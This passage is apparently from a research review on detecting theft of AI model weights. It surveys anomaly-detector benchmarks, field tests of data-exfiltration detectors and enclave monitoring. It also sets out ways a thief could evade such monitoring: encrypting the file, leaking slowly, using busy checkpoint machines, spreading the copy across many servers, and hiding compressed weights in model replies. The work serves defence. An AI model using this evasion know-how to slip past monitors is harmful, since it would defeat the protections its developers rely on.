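The Stanford slides give examples of a good detector and a bad one. The good detector looks for attacks on web applications, which arrive in the values that visitors submit. It measures the length of each value and the mix of characters in it, because one common attack has to send a long block of code and padding, and another uses unusually many full stops and slashes. The bad detector looks for packets with an odd mix of bytes, on the assumption that attacks have one, but nobody has explained why they should.

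Gates and Taylor had similarly recommended choosing the malicious activity first and then asking which of its traits would look anomalous. Rimmer and colleagues saw researchers moving in this direction, with separate detectors for botnets, floods of traffic and long-running intrusions, where the target can be exfiltration. They thought such detectors were unlikely to work on other attacks, but suggested that perhaps they shouldn't have to.

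### Whether a weight enclave is narrow enough

A weight enclave is an isolated part of a data centre that holds the weights and only the systems that need them. It seems ideal for applying the remedy. Little public evidence exists about how traffic behaves inside one, so the case for doing this must rely largely on reasoning and on results from other fields.

An enclave that only answers users runs a handful of programs, which load the weights, run the model, pass on replies and write logs. Its machines send data to a few known destinations. The defenders also know which file the thief wants and how large it is.

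Narrowing the environment improves precision even if the detector gets no better. In the invented example of a developer with 10,000 machines, a 1 per cent false alarm rate gave a precision of 0.37 per cent. Suppose instead that every route out of the enclave runs through 200 machines, and that the same theft touches 5 of them for 30 days. The theft then accounts for 150 machine-days, or about 1 in 490 rather than 1 in 24,000. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the team gets two false alarms a day instead of 100, and precision rises to about 16 per cent. If the false alarm rate were 0.1 per cent, precision would be 65 per cent. The improvement holds only if the thief can't reach another copy of the weights outside the enclave.

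The known purpose of the machines also allows better features. At four to five bytes of English text per token, a service that produces a million tokens a second sends out roughly 400 gigabytes of text a day, so a 2-terabyte file equals about five days of replies. Demand may triple at midday, but the tokens and the bytes should then rise together. A detector that scores bytes per token can therefore ignore most of the burstiness that would confuse one that scores bytes alone. (A thief might hide weights inside the replies themselves, which calls for checks on their content.)

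The semantic gap also narrows, because if only the loading program needs to read the weight file, an alarm about another program reading it has few innocent explanations. But this weakens the case for machine learning, since a fixed list of permitted programs and destinations would catch the same event without a baseline. The Stanford slides suggest using machine learning to discover which features matter and then building a detector without it. Machine learning is still useful for monitoring permitted programs, because an intruder who takes over the loading program can read the file without violating the list.

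The first objection is that the ratio of bytes to tokens is less stable than it seems. Sending a reply in pieces adds extra data to each piece, and images or audio take far more bytes than text. The baseline therefore has to change whenever the product does.

Research is a bigger difficulty because researchers open the weights with their own tools, start jobs nobody has run before and move checkpoints between systems. The closest evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who tested a detector on a supercomputer's logs. They found the logs extremely irregular, possibly because the machine ran such varied tasks. Without updates, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.74 in the first test period to 0.42 in the third. A single update with OWAD raised the third-period score to 0.65 and cut false alarms from 6,585 to 2,519, which is still a lot. In a separate set of login records, one user legitimately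 connected to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. An engineer trying to fix a failing training run could easily produce a similar pattern.

Software updates cause trouble even in places that hardly change. The power grid where Han and colleagues tested OWAD was stable enough that they checked for drift only every nine weeks. They report false alarms for three devices:

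| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update to the detector | Week 18, detector updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update needed |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services started after a reboot. On device B, the number of users and their file transfers had changed dramatically. The updated detector did far better on both devices, so the loss in performance was largely reversible. The researchers had no confirmed attacks to test with, so they couldn't tell whether the updated detector would still have caught one.

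An AI developer that installs new software every week would have to repeat that repair every week, with only a few days of data each time. But unlike most network operators, it chooses when the software changes, so it could run each release in a test enclave with worthless weights, learn the new baseline there, and install the software and the baseline together. This would work only to the extent that the test load resembled real demand. It would be much harder for research, where the people running the jobs often don't know in advance what they will need.

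In an enclave that only serves users and has controlled releases, four of the six premises weaken. Novelty is easier to find because the developer can list nearly everything normal. The semantic gap shrinks for reads of the weight file and for new destinations, though an unexplained rise in permitted traffic remains ambiguous. Benign variation becomes manageable between releases. The shortage of test data matters less for false alarms, which the developer can count on its own machines, but there are still no real thefts to measure detection against. In a research enclave, the premises about the semantic gap and benign variation still mostly hold.

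The other two premises still hold in both kinds of enclave. A missed theft is irreversible, and a false alarm causes serious disruption if the response is to cut off a service that customers are using. Attackers can adapt, and they can learn exactly what to imitate from a short list of permitted programs and destinations.

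## What benchmark scores measured and why they mislead

Most published evidence on learned detectors comes from benchmarks, which are recordings of network traffic or system activity with the attacks labelled. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023), in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, observed that papers on learned network detectors were appearing at an unprecedented rate, and that most followed a set pattern ending in outstanding scores on public datasets. Accuracy above 99 per cent is common, but it often reflects how the dataset was made.

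### How researchers score a detector

In a typical test, software groups the recorded packets into flows and describes each flow with about 80 measurements, such as duration and average packet size. Researchers shuffle the flows, train the detector on perhaps three-quarters of them and test it on the rest. They then report accuracy, precision, the detection rate (often called "recall"), the F1 score or the AUC. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen benign event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

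A detector can be highly accurate on CICIDS2017, a widely used benchmark from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, and still miss entire types of attack. About a fifth of the benchmark's 2.8 million flows are attacks. Port scans and two kinds of flooding attack, which generate huge numbers of connections, make up 93 per cent of the attack flows. Infiltration, in which the attacker works from a machine inside the network, accounts for 36 flows. A detector that missed every flow from infiltration, bots and web attacks but classified everything else correctly would be 99.85 per cent accurate.

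The large share of attacks also inflates precision. A detector with a 99 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false alarm rate would have a precision of 96 per cent on this mix of flows, compared with about 0.4 per cent in the earlier example of 10,000 machines.

### DARPA's simulated air base

The first large public benchmark came from evaluations that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Real traffic was too sensitive to share, so the laboratory simulated traffic from an Air Force base and, in 1998, inserted about 300 attacks into ten weeks of it. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, called the evaluations the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison, but criticised them in detail.

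McHugh mainly criticized the benign traffic. The laboratory said it resembled traffic at real bases but published no evidence that a detector would raise as many false alarms on the simulated traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless junk, including malformed packets and sudden storms from badly written software, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it. The volume was also suspiciously low. On the four days McHugh sampled, a base with "hundreds" of workstations averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, the published false-alarm counts were probably far too low.

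The attacks were unrealistic too. They included similar numbers of break-ins, floods and probes, although probes were by far the most common in practice. Nearly all the attacks other than probes hit a handful of machines, so a participant could have cut false alarms by ignoring the other machines on the base. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this. He accepted that the artificial setting might not have affected the results, but thought the laboratory should have checked.

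Researchers continued to use the DARPA recordings for years. KDD Cup 99, a dataset made for a data-mining competition, and its later revision, NSL-KDD, derive from them.

### Errors in CICIDS2017

In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) checked CICIDS2017 against the original packets and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20 per cent of its flows. The dataset had been designed to avoid the faults of older ones.

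The most common error came from the program that built the flows. A TCP connection closes only after both sides have sent a closing signal, but the program ended each flow at the first one. The few packets that followed became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These leftover flows made up 25.9 per cent of the dataset.

The labels were also flawed because the dataset's makers had assigned them by address and time. Any connection between an attacking machine and its victim during the attack counted as malicious, even if the attacker sent nothing. Engelen and colleagues moved these empty connections into a separate "attempted" category. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the old and new versions of the dataset.

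| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web attack, password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Web attack, script injection | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Web attack, database injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 on both versions, so a researcher who reported only that figure would have seen no difference. Several of the corrected classes are also so small that their scores are based on a few test flows.

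The classifier trained on the old version had learned to recognise failed connections rather than bots, because two-thirds of the infected machines' attempts to reach their controller had failed. One of the flooding attacks didn't work at all, because it depended on keeping each connection open and the tool instructed the server to close it.

In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues reported many more errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and released corrected versions. They concluded that the errors undermined the findings of many papers. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reported further flaws in the labels and packet capture.

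### Attacks that one measurement gives away

A benchmark can be correctly labelled and still be easy. In the thesis *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (2025, partly published with Engelen and others in 2024), Flood trained classifiers on one measurement at a time for each of more than 65 classes of attack in seven datasets. A single measurement often separated the attack from benign traffic perfectly or nearly so, even when it had no obvious connection with how the attack worked.

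In the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017, a classifier could identify a flooding attack called Hulk almost perfectly from the amount of data a machine offers to accept at the start of a connection. CICIDS2017 contains the same attack, but a classifier using that measurement failed to identify a single Hulk flow there, because it had learned a detail of one simulation.

An easy dataset can make a complex detector look necessary when a simple one would score as well. LUCID, a neural network for detecting floods, takes up to 100 values from each flow. In *Flood*, a random forest that used three values matched LUCID's F1 score of 0.997 on CICIDS2017. All the floods in that dataset attacked the same web page, so 97 per cent of the replies were the same size to within 1 per cent.

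CADE, a system that looks for activity unlike anything in its training data, could use an even simpler clue, the time of each flow. Its developers had left the times in the data, and each attack in the 2018 dataset happened within a short period. When Flood and Engelen removed the times, the F1 score for infiltration fell from 0.9999 to 0.05. When they also corrected the labels, it rose to 0.996, but the score for password guessing fell to zero. Because the scores changed so much, none of them is much use for predicting how well the system would perform in practice.

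One of the seven datasets, Bot-IoT, has a class called "Theft", which covers data theft and keystroke recording. In the version described in the University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets*, theft accounts for 1,651 of about 17 million flows, and attacks of all kinds make up 99.7 per cent. Flood found that a single measurement identified the theft class perfectly in a condensed version of the dataset, and that some of the supposed thefts had targeted closed ports, where no program was accepting connections. A good score on this class is therefore almost no evidence of how well a detector would catch weight theft.

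Flood also reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets, most of them from leading conferences. Only a few showed any sign that the researchers had looked at the underlying packets.

### Pitfalls in thirty leading papers

Benchmark scores also mislead for reasons other than bad data. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Daniel Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on intrusion detection, malware and other subjects, published over ten years at the field's four top conferences. They looked for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper.

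The most common pitfall was sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem. It was at least partly present in 90 per cent of the papers. Data snooping, in which a detector benefits from information it wouldn't have in use, affected 73 per cent. An example is training a detector on Tuesday's and Thursday's traffic and testing it on Wednesday's. More than half the papers had tested only in a laboratory, used unsuitable performance measures or failed to consider properly how an attacker might respond to the detector. The papers discussed the pitfall in only 22 per cent of cases. Forty-nine of the researchers who wrote them answered a survey, and all agreed their own work might suffer from at least one pitfall.

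Arp and colleagues used *Kitsune* (2018), a detector built from autoencoders, to show how much a missing comparison can matter. Kitsune takes 115 measurements of each packet, passes them to 12 small autoencoders and combines their errors in a final autoencoder. The test data were a two-hour recording of a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices, during which a simulated Mirai botnet infection began to spread.

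A simpler method, tested against Kitsune, counted packets in a sliding ten-second window. It used the lower quartile Q₁ and the upper quartile Q₃ from a clean stretch of traffic, which are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the counts. It flagged any window whose count fell below Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) or above Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁). At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, this method detected 99.6 per cent of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2 per cent.

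The rule did better because the attack changed the volume of traffic drastically, and the benign traffic even seemed to stop when the attack began. Arp and colleagues argued that an easy test can't justify a complicated detector. They didn't claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where it would probably be a tiny share of the traffic. A test that stages a weight theft at full speed can't justify a complicated detector either, because a simple byte counter might catch the theft just as well.

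### Training on one network and testing on another

A better test is to train a detector on one network and test it on another. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) did this with four datasets. Detectors trained on labelled attacks lost 56 per cent of their performance on average on an unfamiliar dataset, and none worked well across every pair of datasets. Detectors trained without labels lost 28 per cent of their F1 score, though they started from lower scores. Isolation forests did better than two methods that draw a boundary around normal data when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but did worse than those methods when the data came from different ones.

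More recent results are similar. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), the random forest scored best when tested on the dataset it was trained on, but its score dropped sharply on a second dataset. The same happened when the researchers swapped the two datasets. A simpler classifier found only 5.41 per cent of the attacks in one of the tests. Part of the drop came from the comparison itself, because the datasets had only seven measurements in common. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites a study of industrial networks in which the average F1 score across classes fell by up to 30 percentage points.

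Some detectors work on attacks or data they were not trained on. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) found that detectors missed most attacks from other networks, but one that had never trained on botnets identified them with an F1 score of 82 per cent. In *NIDS Neural Networks Using Sliding Time Window Data Processing with Trainable Activations* (2024), the detection rate for port scans sometimes stayed above 99 per cent on new data, although other results varied drastically between training runs. There is less reason to expect a theft detector to transfer, because a port scan looks much the same on any network, while whether a large copy looks unusual depends on how a company normally moves its files.

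An AI developer would train its detector on its own traffic, so it shouldn't expect the detector to lose half its performance on the first day. But the results mean the developer can't rely on a score that a researcher or vendor obtained elsewhere.

### Provenance graphs and a list of program names

Some of the detectors most relevant to weight theft monitor activity on machines rather than network traffic. They learn from provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and connections affect one another. If a program reads a checkpoint and then connects to an outside address, the graph links the file to the address. An analyst can follow the links even if other activity happened in between.

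In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) retested several of these detectors on four recordings from a later DARPA programme. They kept the final period of each recording for testing and set each threshold at the highest score the detector had given to benign activity in an earlier period. They also repeated the training with different random starting values, because a good result from one lucky run can be mistaken for evidence of a better design.

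One study compared learned detectors with an allowlist, which flags any program whose name or location didn't appear in the training data. The allowlist matched or beat the selected learned detectors on key performance measures at a fixed threshold. Bilot and colleagues had earlier found that Velox, a lightweight detector, could equal or outperform more complex ones on many DARPA datasets.

The exception was a recording called Theia, which had fuller and more varied information about each event. On that recording, the researchers' own neural network, Theseus, was clearly better than the other learned detectors at ranking suspicious programs and at finding the ones involved in the attack. On the other three recordings, Theseus had no clear advantage over simpler methods. This suggests that better logs may help more than a better model, which is encouraging for a developer that can decide what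 its own machines record.

The allowlist result also supports using a fixed list of permitted programs for a weight enclave. But the result depends on attackers bringing in programs with unfamiliar names. A benchmark full of such names can't show whether a learned detector would do better than the list against an intruder who uses the engineers' own tools.

Guerra and colleagues also distinguish detecting an attack from identifying enough of it to reconstruct what happened, two tasks that a single score can conflate. A common measure gives a detector full credit for correctly flagging any part of an attack. Several detectors did well on that measure but identified too little of the attack to help an investigator reconstruct it. One correct alarm could be enough to stop a weight theft if an analyst can tell it from the false ones.

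### Language models and the same old datasets

Researchers have begun to add language models to intrusion detectors, and some of the evaluations have familiar faults. *From Detection to Response* (2026) describes a system in which a group of neural networks detects attacks and a language model looks up security guidance and explains what to do. The system scored 99.84 per cent accuracy on the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017 and 95.30 per cent on another dataset, UNSW-NB15. The paper presents these scores as evidence of "strong generalization capability".

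The evidence is weaker than that. The researchers changed how they balanced the training data for each dataset, which means they retrained the system instead of testing it on an unfamiliar network. The first dataset is one of the two in which Liu and colleagues found extensive errors. On the second, Flood could separate attacks from benign traffic with 98 per cent accuracy using only the protocol and a counter that limits how far packets can travel. (The comparison is rough, since the new system may have had to name the type of attack as well.)

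*From Detection to Response* also describes a false alarm rate below 5 per cent as important for keeping analysts from being overwhelmed. With 10,000 machines scored once a day, 5 per cent would mean 500 false alarms a day. The paper also reports that 93.3 per cent of the language model's explanations cited guidance from the US standards agency NIST. That is useful if the alarm is real, but a well-referenced explanation of a false alarm could waste more of an analyst's time than one without references.

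Language models can also inflate benchmark scores in a new way, by recalling answers from their training data. The attackers' addresses and the times of the attacks in CICIDS2017 are public, so a model trained on internet text may have seen them. If researchers leave addresses and times in the test data, the model could use them to recall which traffic was malicious. Testing on traffic recorded after the model's training ended would avoid this.

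### A fair test for weight theft

No public benchmark includes the theft of a multi-terabyte file from an AI developer, so a developer would have to build its own test. The test should use several months of the developer's real traffic as background, including software releases, backups and the movement of checkpoints between storage systems. Engineers would train the detector on the earliest months, set its threshold on benign traffic from a later month, and change neither during the final test.

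To simulate thefts, a team of testers would copy a worthless file of the same size and format as the weights to a machine outside the company. They should vary the speed, account, copying tool, route and number of destinations, and keep some combinations secret from the engineers. Flood similarly varied flooding attacks, generating 60 combinations of connection speed and web page size, where CICIDS2017 has only one. The background must also contain many legitimate bulk copies, or the detector will only have to learn that large copies are unusual. Failed attempts need their own label, as in Engelen and colleagues' corrected data.

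After a first round, the testers should learn how the detector works and try again. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker who knows the system and searches for its weaknesses. The engineers should also run two simple baselines on the same data: a byte counter for each account and a list of permitted programs and destinations. The learned detector is worth the extra work only if it outperforms them.

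The results should include the number of false alarms per day, the share of thefts detected, and how much of the file was copied out before the first alarm. Averages across all thefts aren't enough, because success on easily detected thefts can hide a complete failure to detect slow copying or copying through an engineer's own account.

The test also has to be large. If the detector catches all of 20 staged thefts, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that it detects more than 86 per cent of thefts of that kind. To show a detection rate above 95 per cent with the same confidence, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. Showing that the false alarm rate is below Axelsson's 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 benign machine-days without a false alarm, or a month on 10,000 machines. These figures again assume independent trials, so a month with no software releases would be much weaker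 evidence than the same number of independent machine-days.

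## The record of detectors that watch for data leaving a network

Nobody appears to have published a field test of a detector against the theft of a file as large as a frontier model's weights. The closest evidence comes from researchers who ran detectors on the traffic of real organisations. Using real traffic avoids many faults of the public benchmarks, but the leaks in these tests were usually simulated and a few megabytes or gigabytes in size.

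### Searching for the file's contents

Many companies use data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing messages and files for material that should stay inside the company. It looks for patterns such as card numbers, words such as the name of a secret project, or pieces of known files. Weights seem well suited to matching against known files because the developer has the exact file and can compute a fingerprint, a short number derived from the bytes, for every block of it. A block found in outgoing traffic would have few innocent explanations.

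Content matching fails once the thief changes the bytes. *Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* (Sabir, Ullah and colleagues, 2020), a review of 92 papers, gives the example of a rule that blocks data containing a project's name but misses a leak that conceals the name. Encrypting a weight file changes practically every block, and so does converting the weights from two bytes each to one. A company can route its staff's connections through a proxy that decrypts them, but this doesn't help if the thief encrypted the file beforehand. Content matching is therefore mainly useful against insiders who are careless or in a hurry.

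Even when traffic is encrypted, network probes can log how much data moves, when it moves and which addresses it moves between. They store this in flow records, which summarise each connection without its contents. Engineers turn the records into features such as bytes uploaded, the ratio of uploads to downloads, the number of connections, the rarity of the destinations and the timing pattern of the traffic. They can then compare each machine with its own past, with other machines on the same day, or both.

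### Rare destinations at EMC

A thief's server probably has an address that nobody in the company normally contacts. Yen, Oprea and colleagues used this idea in *Beehive*, a system they tested at the data-storage company EMC for two weeks in April and May 2013. Between 27,000 and 35,000 machines were active on weekdays. The system described each machine's daily activity with 15 features, including new destinations, connections that company policy blocked, unfamiliar software and bursts of connections. It then grouped similar machines and reported the outliers.

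Rarity alone turned out to be a poor clue. EMC's machines contacted about 145,000 destinations a day that were new to the company, between 30 and 40 per cent of the total, mostly because cloud services and content delivery networks use so many addresses. The team cut this to 28,000 by ignoring popular sites and treating all names under one domain as a single destination. *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection* (Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem on a network of about 10,000 machines, which contacted some 2 million outside addresses exactly once in a day. The researchers decided against exempting cloud providers, because a thief can easily open a cloud account to receive the data.

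Beehive reported 784 incidents, an average of 56 a day. The researchers traced 117 of them to malware and considered 81 others suspicious, together a quarter of the total. Another 39 per cent were breaches of company policy, such as video streaming, and the rest were unrecognised but possibly harmless activity. EMC's existing tools had flagged only eight of the 784.

The trial is weak evidence about data theft, though. None of the incident categories was data theft, and none of the 15 features counted uploaded bytes, although the logs recorded them. The researchers couldn't measure misses because nobody knew which machines were infected. The figure of 56 a day also doesn't show how much was wrong at EMC, because the software repeated its grouping until it had at least 50 machines to report.

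### Ranking machines for an analyst

A detector with a daily quota of this kind has to rank its candidates, as the Berkeley laboratory's search for deceptive emails did. Unlike an alarm, a high rank doesn't imply that a machine is compromised. Colajanni, Guido and Marchetti saw this as an advantage, because systems that try to mark machines as compromised run a high risk of false alarms. The drawback is that whether a theft ranks high enough to be noticed depends on what every other machine did that day.

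Marchetti and colleagues designed their ranking specifically for exfiltration and tested it on five months of flow records. Each day the system counts the megabytes that each machine uploads, the outside addresses it contacts and the connections it starts. It divides each count by a typical value for the whole network, so that no single feature swamps the others, and computes three scores:

- The first is the machine's distance from the average of all machines that day.
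- The second is its change from its own past. If x is today's value of a feature and β is its median over the previous 14 days, the relative change is (x − β)/β. The score is the square root of the sum of the three squared changes.
- The third is how unusual the direction of change is. A rise in uploads alone is common, for instance, but a rise in connections while destinations fall is rare.

A weighted sum of the three scores gives each machine its position in the list.

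In the first test, the researchers took a machine that usually uploaded 6.4 megabytes a day and added 40 gigabytes, about the size of one of the databases stolen from the dating site Ashley Madison in 2015. This increased its uploads by a factor of about 6,250, and the detector ranked it first. Ranking by volume alone would have put it third, because two other machines uploaded about 47 and 46 gigabytes that day. When the researchers added 9 gigabytes instead, the detector ranked the machine second, while ranking by volume would have put it seventh.

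They then added leaks of various sizes on each of 140 days, using machines that normally uploaded little, a moderate amount or a lot. The table gives the leaking machine's median position and, in brackets, its position in a simple ranking by uploaded bytes.

| Data leaked in the day | Median uploader | 95th-percentile uploader | 99th-percentile uploader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MB | 117.5 (323) | 225 (129.5) | 50 (38) |
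| 500 MB | 17 (53.5) | 48.5 (51) | 36.5 (26.5) |
| 1 GB | 9.5 (34) | 31 (33) | 29 (20) |
| 10 GB | 2 (5) | 5 (5) | 7 (5) |

The method clearly worked better than sorting by bytes for machines that uploaded little or a moderate amount. For the 99th-percentile uploader, sorting by bytes worked better at every size tested because that machine was already near the top of the list.

The medians reported by Marchetti and colleagues don't support their conclusion that their system would always detect a leak of 500 megabytes a day. When the leaking machine was a 95th-percentile uploader, its median rank was 48.5, so an analyst who checked the top 50 machines could have missed it on nearly half the days. Checking 50 machines a day would have meant 7,000 investigations over the 140 days, and the only known thefts were those the researchers had added.

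Each simulated leak lasted only one day. The baseline is a 14-day median, so a machine that leaked the same amount every day would look normal compared with its own history after about eight days. From then on, only the comparison with other machines would be strong evidence against it.

### Timing on machines that upload all day

A leak too small to stand out by volume may still have unusual timing. *Malicious Overtones* (Powell, 2019) describes a detector that uses only the number of bytes entering and leaving one machine over time, so encryption does not affect it. The detector examines the machine's traffic with each outside address separately, over periods of up to two weeks, and uses a Fourier transform to break the measurements into regular cycles. A program that sends a small block of data every ten minutes, for example, produces a strong cycle at that interval. The detector learns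 which cycles are normal for the machine and flags traffic with a different pattern.

Powell trained the detector on three real systems at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, set the false alarm rate at 2 per cent and tested it on simulated leaks. On an employee's workstation, about three-quarters of exchanges with outside addresses brought in more data than they sent out, so a leak that uploaded ten times as much as it downloaded was easy to catch. The detector used timing to catch between 74 and about 85 per cent of leaks with ordinary-looking volumes, depending on how much the thief varied the timing and size of the transfers.

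The results were worse on servers. On an email gateway, the detector caught between 45 and 72 per cent of the leaks that didn't stand out by volume. On a busy public web server, it caught about half of such leaks when their timing was most regular and only about a fifth when it was irregular, because the server's normal traffic was already heavy, frequent and periodic. The gateway had about 23,000 exchanges in two weeks, so a 2 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 33 false alarms a day from that one machine.

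Powell concluded that once data reach such a server, it is too late to reliably detect their departure. The paper advises defenders to instead monitor traffic inside the network, from the main data stores to the servers.

### Leaks through the internet's address system

The largest field tests cover the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Almost everything online depends on DNS, so companies seldom block it. To leak data through it, malware looks up an invented name that contains a piece of the data, such as "secret123.attacker.com". The system forwards the query to the server responsible for attacker.com, where the thief reads it. Criminals used this method in 2014 to steal the details of 56 million payment cards from the retailer Home Depot.

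In *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017), Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai tested a detector on a week of DNS queries from servers run by Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. The traffic came from at least 100,000 users and peaked at 47 million queries an hour. Every hour, the detector measured six features of the previous six hours of queries to each domain, including their length, how random their characters looked and how many were never repeated. An isolation forest trained on the first day then scored each domain.

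The researchers added traffic from two tools that send other data through DNS and simulated two real malware programs, including the one used against Home Depot. The detector caught all four. Over six days it also flagged 18 harmless domains, 12 of which belonged to security services such as antivirus products that use DNS to check suspicious files. Data was leaving through DNS in those 12 cases, but the company had installed the software that sent it.

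Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai (2023) ran a much larger test in *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention*, comparing four detectors on 255 billion queries from 753 organisations over 21 days. Their own detector doesn't use machine learning. It adds up the characters in all the different names that machines look up under each domain, and raises an alert if the total grows too fast. Training took a week and listing harmless domains took a day, which left 13 days for the test. Their detector raised 17 alerts, of which 15 were false. The isolation forest from the earlier study also flagged the other two domains, but raised 31 false alerts.

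The counter raised 15 false alerts in 13 days across 753 organisations, which is very few. It also raised two true alerts, but neither was a theft. One came from a security company's simulated attack, and the other from a service that lets users tunnel their internet traffic through DNS. In a separate test, the researchers planted simulated infections on about 1,300 machines, and the counter at its strictest setting caught between 92 and 100 per cent of them without a false alarm. These detectors are good at detecting the method, but we can learn little from the trial about how often they would catch a real thief. The researchers also couldn't count misses in the unlabelled traffic.

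Using a day to list harmless domains carries the same risk as any baseline, because the domains used in a theft already under way would have ended up on the list of exceptions.

DNS is an unlikely route for stealing the weights themselves. A query can carry at most 255 bytes, so 2 terabytes would take nearly 8 billion queries, about as many as all 753 organisations sent in 15 hours. But intruders also use DNS to control malware, as the second simulated program did, and a detector might flag that traffic before they reach the weights.

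### Recent tests and who did the measuring

There appears to be no field study from 2024 to 2026 of machine-learning detectors on an organisation's general outgoing traffic. Some newer papers test disguised channels under easier conditions. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) covers I2P, a network that hides who is communicating by relaying traffic through other users' computers. The researchers counted file transfers and file sharing as theft and web browsing as legitimate. Their best classifier caught 2,339 of 2,519 thefts, or 93 per cent, and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of legitimate sessions, which mostly shows that it can tell these activities apart. A developer whose staff don't need I2P could block it.

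*Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested models that detect leaks through encrypted DNS. The two most sensitive detected about 99.99 per cent of malicious traffic with a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent, but the test data came from the same dataset as their training data. A simpler remedy is to block encrypted DNS unless it goes through the company's own server, which can read the queries. Ozery and colleagues note that the US National Security Agency advises this.

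Earlier research has similar gaps. Of the 92 papers that Sabir and colleagues reviewed, 70 per cent reported accuracy, but only 56 per cent reported a false alarm rate and 41 per cent reported precision. Detectors for insiders and long-running targeted attacks, the threats closest to weight theft, had a median false alarm rate of about 6 per cent.

In all the field tests, the people who built the detector also measured its performance. Some also had a commercial interest. Beehive's team included staff from EMC and its security division, RSA, and Akamai employees co-wrote both DNS papers. Outsiders can't repeat most of the tests because the logs are private, but Ozery and colleagues ran one test on a public recording from an internet provider and found all three planted leaks with one false alarm.

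These papers at least state what traffic the researchers used, how long they watched it and what they counted as theft. A vendor's claimed detection rate means little without the same details. There appear to be no independent figures on how well any detector, academic or commercial, catches the theft of a terabyte-sized file.

### Applying the results to model weights

The results carry over best to office computers. The busiest machine on the network Marchetti and colleagues studied uploaded about 47 gigabytes on the day of the first test, so a machine that sent out 2 terabytes in a day would have stood out under either ranking. A thief who kept to 500 megabytes a day would have been much harder to spot, but would have needed 11 years to send out the same 2 terabytes.

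In an AI data centre, some machines routinely send out terabytes. An extra 2 terabytes in a day is a relative change of about 312,500 for a laptop that normally uploads 6.4 megabytes, but only 0.2 for a storage server that normally sends 10 terabytes to another site. Marchetti and colleagues recognised that a thief would do best to use a fairly busy machine, but thought even an expert was unlikely to know enough about the rest of the network to choose well. That assumption is weaker for weight theft, because an intruder could guess that the machines that copy checkpoints between sites are among the busiest.

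Comparing each machine with its peers may work better in a data centre than in an office. Employees with the same job still use their computers differently, whereas hundreds of inference servers may run the same program on similar requests. If one server sends out far more data than the others, a rise in demand can't easily explain it. A thief could avoid standing out by taking over many servers and sending a small part of the weights from each, but that would be much harder to do.

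The detector's speed also matters, because a ranking produced once a day could arrive after a thief has finished a copy that takes four and a half hours. Marchetti and colleagues chose daily counts partly because they thought very short intervals would add too much noise. Ozery and colleagues' counter works in two-minute windows, but its task is easier because few legitimate programs send much data through DNS.

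An inference service resembles Powell's web server more than the workstation, because it exchanges data with many outside addresses at all hours. Powell's advice to monitor internal traffic therefore seems the most useful result for a developer. A full copy of the weights normally moves from storage to a server only when the server starts up or receives a new version, and the developer's software schedules both. A transfer that doesn't match the schedule would be suspicious even if no data had left the network yet. Monitoring these transfers wouldn't catch an intruder who copied the weights from the memory of a server that had loaded them legitimately.

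## Whether slow theft of a very large file is easier or harder to detect

A thief who copies weights slowly makes each day's copying harder to notice but gives the defender more days to notice it. Three simple models suggest that a large file is very hard to steal slowly if normal traffic is steady and the detector adds up small excesses over time. If normal traffic is erratic, or the detector judges each day separately, a patient thief has a good chance of escaping detection.

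### A fixed chance of discovery each day

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled a thief who has taken over an inference server. The owner inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the replies they receive. The theft takes T days:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

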